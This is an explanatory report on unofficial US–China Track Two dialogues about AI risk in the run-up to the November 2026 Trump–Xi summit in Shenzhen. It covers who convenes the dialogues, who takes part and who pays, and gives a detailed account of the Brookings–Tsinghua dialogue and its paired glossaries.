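# Track Two US–China dialogues on AI before the November 2026 Trump–Xi summit

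## What are Track Two dialogues, and why did they matter in 2026?

Track Two dialogues are unofficial meetings between people from countries that are at odds. Participants are mostly scholars, former officials and retired military officers, and they do not speak for their governments. In 2026, Americans and Chinese met in several such dialogues to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as accidents, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and systems that people can no longer reliably stop. Over the same months, the two governments agreed to open official talks on AI and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November, the last time in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is hard to establish whether the unofficial talks helped bring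 about the official ones, because participants keep most of what they say private.

### The three tracks

Diplomats and scholars classify talks between countries by who takes part. In Track One talks, which are official, diplomats, ministers and heads of state speak for their governments. The Trump–Xi meetings were Track One, and so are the AI talks the two governments agreed to hold. Track Two talks are unofficial. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the name "Track Two" in 1981, though the practice was already old.

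Track 1.5 falls between the two, with outside experts meeting serving officials who attend in a private capacity. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, an introduction by a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives a US–China example. From 2004 to 2019, two American research organisations, one after the other, ran a dialogue with China on nuclear strategy, where think-tank experts and retired officials met serving officials and military officers.

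People use the labels Track 1.5 and Track Two more loosely than the formal definitions suggest. Some writers apply "Track 1.5" to meetings with no officials present if the experts come with something close to instructions from home. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York group that convenes both kinds of meeting, describes both as candid, off-the-record exchanges between officials, former officials and policy specialists. A meeting's label is therefore a weak guide to how close it was to a government. It is more useful to know whether any participants held office or had instructions.

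Government instructions also distinguish a backchannel from Track Two. Peter Jones, who teaches international affairs at the University of Ottawa and wrote a book on Track Two, made this distinction in an article for Canadian Government Executive. A backchannel is an official negotiation held discreetly, in which governments choose the participants and tell them what to discuss. Track Two participants have no such instructions and, in Jones's view, should never act as though they did. Outsiders often confuse the two, which feeds rumours of secret deals. For much the same reason, Jones thinks the usual name, "Track Two diplomacy", should not have included the word "diplomacy".

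### How a meeting works

Track Two dialogues follow no standard model, but most share some working habits, which Jones described in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). A convenor, often a third party with no stake in the dispute, organizes and moderates the meeting and finds the money. The sums are small, mostly for airfares and meeting costs, and have traditionally come from large foundations and a few governments, including the American one. Jones argues that a convenor must turn down money that comes with conditions and be open about who is paying, because one who acts as somebody's agent soon loses the participants' trust. Jones, who defends the practice, is describing a norm and gives no count of how often convenors follow it.

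The same small group attends a series of meetings. Convenors like to invite retired senior officials, who know how a ministry works and are still trusted there but no longer have to defend its position. The purpose is to step back from official positions, examine the underlying causes of the dispute and work out alternatives together. Suppose a retired Chinese officer asks what would make the Pentagon distrust a Chinese warning about a malfunctioning AI system. A retired American official can explore possible answers freely, while a serving one can give only the answer that superiors have cleared.

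Participants' freedom to think aloud depends on the rules about attribution. Many dialogues, as Jones noted in Canadian Government Executive, use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it. Under this rule, participants may take notes and use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it or the speaker's institution. Outsiders may learn that a meeting took place and perhaps who attended, but rarely who proposed what or who objected.

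Participants in Track Two dialogues cannot sign anything on behalf of a state, so any document they produce is at most advice. NTI, for instance, set up a Track Two dialogue between American and Russian specialists to produce recommendations on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, while other groups publish nothing.

The hard part is getting the advice to people who can act on it. Jones describes two routes in Global Brief. A participant whom officials know and respect can bring them a proposal and get it a hearing, or someone who sat in the unofficial talks can later join the official team, as Jones says happened before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Neither route is dependable. Officials have no duty to listen, and they tend to be wary of outside proposals, which can complicate their work or weaken their control of an issue. Passing on advice this way also leaves little public record,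 so claims of influence are hard to confirm or refute.

Choosing participants involves a trade-off that practitioners call the autonomy dilemma. Well-connected participants can get a proposal heard, but they are few and may think too much like the officials they used to be. Independent participants are more likely to propose something new, but officials are less likely to trust them. Jones offers no solution beyond staying alert to the risk that the meeting will become an exchange of official positions.

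### Why governments put up with them

One attraction for governments is that they can deny involvement. A government can use private citizens to find out whether the other side would consider an idea, without having proposed it. Jones's example in Global Brief is John Major, who as British prime minister told the House of Commons that talking to the leaders of the IRA "would turn my stomach". His government had by then begun secret discussions through intermediaries. By Jones's distinction, contacts that a prime minister authorises are closer to a backchannel than to Track Two, though Track Two contacts had also taken place in that conflict. Both kinds of contact let officials deny having held an idea that fails.

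The same feature makes officials nervous. George Shultz, US secretary of state in the 1980s, admitted to having been "somewhat leery" of Track Two while in office because he feared it would confuse other countries about Washington's position. More than once, he had the State Department tell a foreign government that an initiative had no American backing. Shultz came to view the practice more favorably after leaving office, but his worry was reasonable. Someone who hears a proposal at an unofficial meeting has to guess whether a ministry supports it or only the person who made it, and a wrong guess can do harm.

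Governments also learn how the other side reasons. A formal statement gives a position, but a long conversation with well-informed people from the other country can show which domestic disputes produced it and which parts are red lines. A dialogue could therefore be useful to both governments even if neither adopted its proposals and nothing from it appeared in an agreement.

Unofficial meetings can also continue when official ones stop. NCAFP cites William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, who defined Track Two as a dialogue between non-officials that fills a gap in the official one. The definition fits 2026 a little awkwardly because American and Chinese leaders were meeting more often than they had for years, but the two governments lacked detailed official discussion of AI.

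### The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

The first meeting took place in Beijing on 14–15 May, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). The two sides agreed to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and the White House adopted Xi's phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". The leaders also agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

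Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The leaders extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also agreed to establish an AI dialogue that would meet in November and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because "super intelligence" is now Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

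The third meeting, on 19 November, lasted about an hour, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described a warm encounter amid new friction over American limits on AI chips. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions no new agreement on AI. Trump, by contrast, vowed in a speech to APEC to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

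To explain why AI rose on this agenda in the spring, two specialists in the Stanford University DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* point to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had released only to a limited extent. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued that Mythos shifted discussion of AI risk from general principles to concrete weaknesses in computer networks. In her reading, Beijing at first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then began to worry that American firms would hold powerful cyber tools while Chinese telecoms and infrastructure lay exposed. Paul Triolo, of the same institute, saw alarm in both capitals as a reason for crisis channels and cooperation on defence. Both are outside interpretations of what the governments were thinking, though they fit the timing.

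If Lee and Triolo are right, conditions in 2026 were close to what scholars call a "ripe" moment, when officials are looking for new approaches and outside ideas have the most influence. The two governments had promised in May to discuss AI, but the dialogue they agreed to in September was not due to meet until November. Experts who had already discussed AI with their counterparts had something to offer officials during those six months, whether or not officials used it.

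### NPR's report of 18 September

NPR, the American public radio network, published its report on the dialogues on 18 September 2026. Its main claim, supported by quotes from people involved, was that unofficial US–China talks on AI were busy while official relations were tense. The report came out two months before the Shenzhen meeting and five days before Xi's visit to Washington began, so the two governments had not yet announced the SI Dialogue or the incident channel.

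On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described developers who hid their requests by sending them along several routes and who bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported these details and the response of the Chinese foreign ministry, which called the accusations unfounded and also asked for more cooperation.

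China's commerce ministry was harsher. Its spokesperson said on 9 September that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that China would take countermeasures if Washington used it as an excuse to suppress Chinese firms. The advisory itself accepted that distillation can be legitimate, as Chen and Li (2026) acknowledged in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times. The dispute is therefore less about the technique than about whether Chinese firms broke the American companies' terms of use to access their models.

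The dispute also involved chips. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the commerce ministry called the advisory further evidence that Washington wants a monopoly over computing power. The American agencies said that distillation helps Chinese developers narrow the technology gap, and a major purpose of the chip controls is to widen that gap. But when the specialists at DigiChina wrote in May, Washington had approved sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, and Beijing was holding them up because it was reluctant to depend on American technology.

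It was fair to call official relations "tense" in mid-September, but the two governments were still talking. On the day of the advisory, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. On the weekend of 19–20 September, immediately after NPR's report, Bessent met Chinese officials to prepare the summit. According to Berkowitz, he concentrated on the incident channel.

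## Who convened the dialogues, and who took part?

The people NPR interviewed do not all belong to the same dialogue. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) quotes Sarah Beran, incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (a New York non-profit), and Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It also quotes Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general with years of experience in unofficial talks on military AI.

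Nobody seems to publish a full list of these dialogues. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted 12 between China and the West, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* by the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel. Some of the 12 may have involved no Americans. For example, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group in Geneva, held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the meetings.

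### The National Committee

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations has taken part in exchanges with China since the table-tennis visits of 1972. It runs eight Track Two dialogues, on subjects from healthcare to maritime law, according to its *Dialogue* page. The digital economy dialogue deals most directly with AI. The Committee began it in 2019 with the Guanchao Cyber Forum, part of a Chinese internet security conference, and has partnered with the China-U.S. Green Fund since 2022.

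The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy held its eighth round in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, with AI, semiconductors and wireless networks on the agenda. Unlike most Track Two groups, its participants publish a joint text with their names at the end. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists eight Americans and at least twice as many Chinese. The participants thought AI had become important enough to consider a separate dialogue on it, focused on commercial uses and good safety practice.

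Two other National Committee dialogues met in the same period. Neither had AI among its announced topics, though participants may still have raised it. The strategic security dialogue, which dates from 1999, held its 15th round in Guizhou province on 20–22 October 2025 with the China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies. Its topics included Taiwan, the South China Sea and cybersecurity, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*. The economic dialogue held its 30th round in Shanghai on 14–15 April 2026. According to SAIF's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026), Charlene Barshefsky, a former US trade representative who chairs the National Committee, led the Americans, and Tu Guangshao, a former executive vice mayor of Shanghai,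 led the Chinese.

### Think tanks

Kennedy told NPR about a wide-ranging dialogue on economics that includes AI, but it is unclear which CSIS dialogue this is. CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange* mentions two, one on foreign policy and one on science and technology. Both began early in the pandemic and meet throughout the year. CSIS does not give dates or name its Chinese counterparts.

Even less is on record about the dialogues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. Scott Singer, who co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative, convenes Track Two talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the biographical note under his *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). The note gives no partner, date or participants.

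NCAFP is a separate organisation from the National Committee, despite their similar full names. It held its annual US–China conference on 11 May 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. The conference covered the whole relationship, including AI. *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026) lists all 20 participants. Only four worked at institutions in China, while nine were NCAFP staff, officers or trustees. NCAFP also runs a working group of younger scholars with CISS. Before the summit, the group's members published essays as NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026).

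CISS also holds a dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The two institutions started it in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

### The talks that Sacks and Shanahan attended

Sacks told NPR that several Track Two discussions on AI took place in Shanghai and Beijing during the summer of 2026, and called them "very substantive". NPR's report does not identify the hosts. Sacks also took part in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2025 U.S.-China People's Dialogue*, but that meeting was about mistrust between the two societies, and the other Americans included a musician and a biotech executive.

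More has been published about Shanahan's dialogue. Shanahan was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and joined the talks around 2020, just after retiring. The group met in Thailand in May 2024, the same month as the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the series in some detail, based on interviews with Shanahan and an anonymous former senior US official, but does not identify who convenes it. NPR's interview suggests that Shanahan was still in contact with Chinese experts in 2026, but not that this series was still running.

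### Scientists and third-country hosts

AI scientists mostly meet in other forums, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading researchers from many countries and so are not strictly a US–China dialogue. Signatories of the IDAIS joint statements include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The scientists first met in Oxford in 2023, and the latest meeting listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* was in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025.

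The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) organised a smaller meeting in Vienna on 5 December 2025, where American and Chinese experts from outside government discussed AI and nuclear energy. Two non-proliferation research centres, one American and one Viennese, helped arrange it. The meeting came just after an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium on the same subject, so people could stay on for it. GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) mentions no Chinese co-organiser.

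The convenors' own publications therefore confirm eight dialogues that cover AI or technology more generally.

| Convenor | Chinese partner | Began | Subject | Participants | Latest known meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | China-U.S. Green Fund | 2019 | Digital economy, including AI and chips | Former officials, scholars, business people | Beijing, 28–31 October 2025 |
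| Brookings | CISS | October 2019 | AI and national security | Security and technology experts, former officials | 14 rounds by June 2026 |
| CSIS | Not named | Early in the pandemic | Science and technology | Not published | Meets through the year |
| Carnegie | Not named | Not published | AI | AI experts | Not published |
| NCAFP, annual conference | None named | Not published | Whole relationship, including AI | Scholars, former officials, congressional researchers | 11 May 2026 |
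| NCAFP, working group | CISS | Not published | Whole relationship, including AI | Younger scholars | Essays published May 2026 |
| GCSP | None named | December 2025 | AI and nuclear energy | Non-government experts | Vienna, 5 December 2025 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Several Chinese scientists | 2023 | Extreme risks from AI | AI scientists | Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 |

Two more meetings look relevant, but the evidence for them comes from parties other than the organisers. In December 2025, the Beijing think tank Grandview and the British mediation charity Inter Mediate held the third round of a dialogue on strategic security in Beijing, with AI and nuclear security on the agenda. This account comes from the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) in Hong Kong, which supported the dialogue. On 25 August 2026, a Track 1.5 dialogue set up in 2023 brought the Asia Society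 together with Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks in Beijing. Its agenda included cooperation on AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which relies on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

### Who is in the room, and who is not

Former officials are the most prominent American participants. Beran spent 23 years in the US Foreign Service, including as the senior China official on Joe Biden's National Security Council and as deputy head of the embassy in Beijing, according to the US-China Business Council's *Trump-Xi Summit*. Colin Kahl, who presented the Brookings dialogue at an event in January 2025, was under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, according to the event transcript (Brookings, 2025). Retired officers are fewer but often senior. The Americans at the Grandview meeting included Mike Mullen,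 a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and James Ellis, a former commander of US nuclear forces.

Most of the rest are scholars and think-tank staff. Business people also attend the digital economy dialogue. In 2025 the Americans included an insurance executive, an adviser to a private equity firm and a technology industry lobbyist, and the Chinese delegation included an executive from the silicon company NSIG and the executive secretary of the national semiconductor association.

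Employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models are largely missing from these dialogues. None of the eight Americans in Beijing worked for one, nor did any of the 20 people at NCAFP's conference. The closest case on a published list may be Lee Kai-Fu, an investor who heads Sinovation Ventures and its AI institute. Georgetown University's *U.S. and Chinese Scholars Hold a Virtual Dialogue* reports that he joined a virtual meeting. Carnegie and CSIS don't publish participants' names, so employees of these companies could be attending their talks.

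This is a serious gap if the subject is how to test a model or what to do when one malfunctions. The digital economy group itself recommended bringing in AI companies. It also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control (situations in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system). Singer has urged the US government to work closely with developers in its official talks, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind. None of these sources explains why developers stay away. One possible reason is that company lawyers advise against going, since each government accuses the other side of abusing its technology.

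A mismatch in expertise can spoil a meeting. In Singer's account of the official talks in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Unofficial convenors can avoid this by agreeing on the participants in advance, but the lists from the digital economy dialogue suggest that they do not always match the two sides' expertise closely. The Chinese delegation included the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits and other academics in technical fields, while the American delegation was mostly policy and business people.

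People who doubt that talking to China is worthwhile may also be under-represented. Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official talks on AI safety by their value and the chance of progress. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six were involved in Track Two work on AI safety. Both groups considered the topics valuable, but the Track Two participants were more optimistic about progress on nearly every one. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance. This difference would be expected if people who think the meetings are pointless turn down invitations, but it is at most weak evidence because Kimmel found the respondents through personal contacts and referrals. Years of failed negotiations may also have made the former officials too pessimistic.

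Some of the same people and institutions took part in more than one dialogue. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, was in the Chinese delegation at the digital economy dialogue and at NCAFP's conference, and CISS is the partner in two of the other dialogues. Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University, is listed for both the Grandview and Georgetown meetings. On the American side, Graham Webster of Stanford was in the digital economy delegation and had earlier been responsible for Yale Law School's Track Two dialogues with China for five years, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). Regular contact builds the trust that such meetings need. But when two dialogues reach the same conclusion, they may have reached it through the same people, so an official should not treat the two as independent support for it.

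### Are the Chinese participants independent?

Most Chinese universities and research academies are state institutions, so an American who meets a Chinese scholar may be talking indirectly to the Chinese state. Some participants also have formal political roles. Jia, for example, sits on the standing committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body led by the Communist Party. In the essays NCAFP published in May, Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, wrote that he met officials, academics and "government-connected researchers" on a single trip.

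Chinese participants often follow the official line. At NCAFP's conference, according to Thornton and Sparkman, they gave priority to "respect for China's core interests", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Similarly, in the working group's essays, Werner sharply criticises American politics, while Sun Chenghao of CISS and Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes of International Studies do not criticise a single Chinese policy. These essays were signed and published just before a summit, so the writers may well be franker in private.

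There are some signs that Chinese participants can depart from their government's line. In the digital economy dialogue, the Chinese side accepted in writing that Beijing's retaliatory limits on rare earth exports could cost China market share, a modest concession about a policy their government was using as leverage at the time. Chinese experts also differ over what to do about AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views in May 2026. Xiao argued for narrow technical steps, while Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted that countries in the Global South must have a place in AI governance. Concordia AI judges that such views are not government policy but help to shape the debate inside China.

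The autonomy dilemma applies to the Chinese participants, but people who attend the meetings tend to say that these participants are worth talking to because they are close to the government. The anonymous former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, reasoning that the Americans had come to share information and that it would spread faster in an intelligence report. Kennedy told NPR that Track Two dialogues need some support from both governments to work.

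The Chinese participants' closeness to the government explains how messages reach Beijing, but it doesn't make the replies easier to interpret. Shanahan told NPR that in 2026, Chinese participants said for the first time that AI is too important not to discuss, even though China is behind in some areas. They may have changed their minds, or Beijing may have wanted the Americans to hear this. The American participants have little way to tell which without seeing what Chinese officials do afterward.

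### Are the Americans?

American participants also have contact with their government. Beran, who served on the National Security Council, told NPR that officials at the time floated ideas in Track Two meetings for resuming military talks with China, then took them into formal negotiations. Before the meeting in Thailand, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and planned to do so again afterwards. The anonymous former official described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer".

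Published lists do not always show these ties. Dennis Blair, who led the American side of the digital economy dialogue, is listed as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina. He is also a retired admiral and a former director of national intelligence, as any Chinese participant would know. NCAFP's conference, which it labels Track Two, included two current employees of the Congressional Research Service. They work for the government, doing research for members of Congress, but do not make policy.

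Some Americans also defend dialogue in terms that would confirm a Chinese sceptic's suspicions. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued at an Asia Society event in July that talking shows Washington where China is heading with AI. Chu added that refusing to talk would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was discussing official talks, but the argument applies equally to unofficial ones.

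Former officials who hope to return to government have another reason to be cautious, since a proposal that looks soft on China could count against them later. Other participants have commercial interests. Beran was a partner at Macro Advisory Partners, which sells advice on geopolitical risk, and Paul Triolo attended the digital economy dialogue as a partner at the consultancy DGA Albright Stonebridge Group. Well-placed Chinese contacts are valuable in that business. None of this shows that anyone adjusted their views to suit these interests, and readers can at least see participants' employers in the published lists.

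The two sides still differ in that Americans can and do contradict their government in public. Beran told the US-China Business Council before the Beijing summit that there was no consensus on what the administration's China policy was. But in 2026, many of the Americans may be too far from the administration rather than too close to it. The National Security Council used to run the preparations for a presidential visit, but Beran advised companies in the same interview that the embassy in Beijing was now probably the best point of contact. Kahl and Beran both served under Biden, and their old offices may no longer be where decisions on China are made. The Grandview meeting did include Stephen Biegun, who was deputy secretary of state in Trump's first term.

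### Who pays

Among convenors that disclose their funding, foundations pay for much of the work. NCAFP thanked the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Henry Luce Foundation for making its May conference possible. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation had funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue as of April 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The Luce Foundation also supports CSIS's exchanges with Peking University, but CSIS does not say whether that money covers its Track Two dialogues.

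The joint text from the digital economy dialogue names no funder. The National Committee accepts donations and has corporate supporters, and its Chinese partner is an investment fund whose chairman led the Chinese delegation. These facts do not show who paid for the meeting in Beijing. GCSP's summary of the Vienna meeting and Singer's biography at Carnegie do not mention funding either. CUSEF's support for the Grandview dialogue is the only funding from the Chinese side that any of these organisations has disclosed, and CUSEF announced it without giving an amount.

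## How does the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue work?

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS has the fullest public record of any unofficial US–China talks on AI. Each side has published reports and a glossary, and five members discussed the work at an online event in January 2025. Almost everything public about the meetings comes from their organizers and participants, who have reason to speak well of them.

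### Origins and changes of subject

Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, helped come up with the idea. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of the online event, he recalled that around 2018 many people had become convinced that AI was advancing very fast, because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. People in both capitals were talking about an arms race. Meserole and others feared that each country would build up military AI because it misread what the other was doing. They chose a two-country format because they believed that norms on nuclear weapons had first taken shape between two superpowers and then spread.

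Xiao Qian of CISS says Brookings proposed a dialogue on AI and national security after Tsinghua held a session on AI governance in July 2019 at its World Peace Forum, an annual security conference. Brookings made the proposal to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to pay for the meetings, instead traces them to a conversation with an unnamed "very senior leader".

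Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the first three rounds. Participants kept the talks confidential for 14 months, until Fu and Allen described them in a pair of essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). The agenda at that time was military. Participants discussed whether to put some targets or places off limits to AI weapons, how much human oversight such weapons need, whether to restrict the data used to train them, and what the two countries should do about international norms. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels of automation. Both teams agreed that AI weapons must comply with international law and operate under "appropriate" human oversight, a term that leaves open how much oversight is required.

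| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | October 2019, February 2020, October 2020 | Beijing, Munich, online | AI weapons: targets, oversight, data, norms |
| 4–7 | By September 2023 | No details published | No details published |
| 8 | Between September 2023 and February 2024 | No details published | International AI governance (planned) |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
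| 10–11 | By January 2025 | No details published | No details published |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Tiers of risk, non-state actors, nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, tiers of risk, non-state actors |

The teams met three times in the first year or so, then only four times in almost three years, while the pandemic stopped travel and US–China relations got worse. They have met seven times since. Xiao said at the online event that new sanctions made the talks harder, and that the state of relations had limited progress. Meserole thought it helped that members had got to know each other in person before they had to meet by video. Xiao also said they were encouraged by the precedent of a joint glossary of nuclear terms, which the five officially recognised nuclear powers, including the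 United States and China, had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

By 2025 the subject had widened from weapons to AI systems in general. In Dubai, more than 30 members discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The next round, in Munich, drew over 40 people and added biological security and alignment (methods to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) to the agenda, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026). The agenda widened as the technology changed. In 2019 the obvious danger was a weapon that picked the wrong target, but by 2025 anyone could use a general-purpose model, including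 people with bad intentions.

Members then wrote up some of this material separately. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* builds on remarks that Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, made at one round. On the Chinese side, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) published six essays in Chinese on the same subject in March. Tsinghua CISS published five more in June, on topics from military AI to disinformation.

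### The two teams

In April 2024, Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) listed 17 members of the CISS team and mentioned "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Most of the 17 were university and think-tank researchers. Xiao described a larger pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, who contribute even when they cannot attend and hold their own meetings between rounds.

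CISS published a separate list of the 14 people who worked on its glossary. Two were retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. Two others were professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. Employees of a military university are "unofficial" only in a loose sense, but they are also likely to know how the Chinese military uses a term.

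The Americans are harder to count, because Brookings credits its glossary to "the U.S. experts involved" without naming them. Kahl has led the team since about 2023. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford designs its war games. Meserole has moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry body founded by leading American developers. The move gives the dialogue at least an indirect link to those companies.

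### Memos, dinners and war games

Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how each understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful ones dealt with the ways AI systems fail. If American planners believe the Chinese do not know how unreliable military AI can be, they may expect China to rush it into service and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. A Chinese memo that lists the failures Americans worry about removes one argument for hurrying. Meserole believes the memos did weaken this argument, but gave no example of a military programme that slowed as a result.

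Meserole said that dinners and conversations outside the formal sessions helped build trust among members, as did their early agreement to stay out of the public eye.

Schneider's war games began as short hypothetical cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon that fires by accident. The cases left out which country had caused the accident so that nobody had to defend their own side. When the two sides could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on mixed teams and tried to stop a mistake from turning into a war. The two sides took turns writing the cases, and Schneider found that each side's choice of cases showed what it feared most.

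Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member who studies cybersecurity, recalled that almost everyone in the games kept insisting on a human in the loop. This is only partly reassuring, because the players were experts who had volunteered to discuss how to avoid accidents and had no superiors to answer to or troops under fire. Officers in a real crisis might delegate more to machines.

### How the teams built the glossaries

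Members set up a terminology working group because they found they lacked shared definitions for basic terms, which made it hard to be sure what the other side meant. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings proposed 42, and 25 terms were on both lists. The plan at a September 2023 video meeting was to write a joint glossary of these terms, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023).

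The teams published two glossaries instead of a shared one. In Munich in February 2024, they compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published for the first six terms. Brookings explained in April that the teams did not want a lowest-common-denominator definition. A single text would have hidden the disagreements that the exercise was supposed to find.

Each side wrote its own definitions, and the two lists share mainly their headings, which range from weapons to the relationship between humans and machines. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who worked on the terms, said at the online event that the aim was partly "understanding why we define things differently". CISS's 2024 report that the teams had reached "joint interpretation" of 25 terms is therefore misleading, as is China Daily's description of the product as a shared glossary.

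For Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts relied heavily on Pentagon directives and the Pentagon's dictionary. The Chinese experts drew on a 2011 military glossary, encyclopaedias, national technical standards and a paper China had submitted to the United Nations. Schneider said at the online event that the United States had published more of its policy on military AI than China had, which may be why the Chinese used a mixture of sources.

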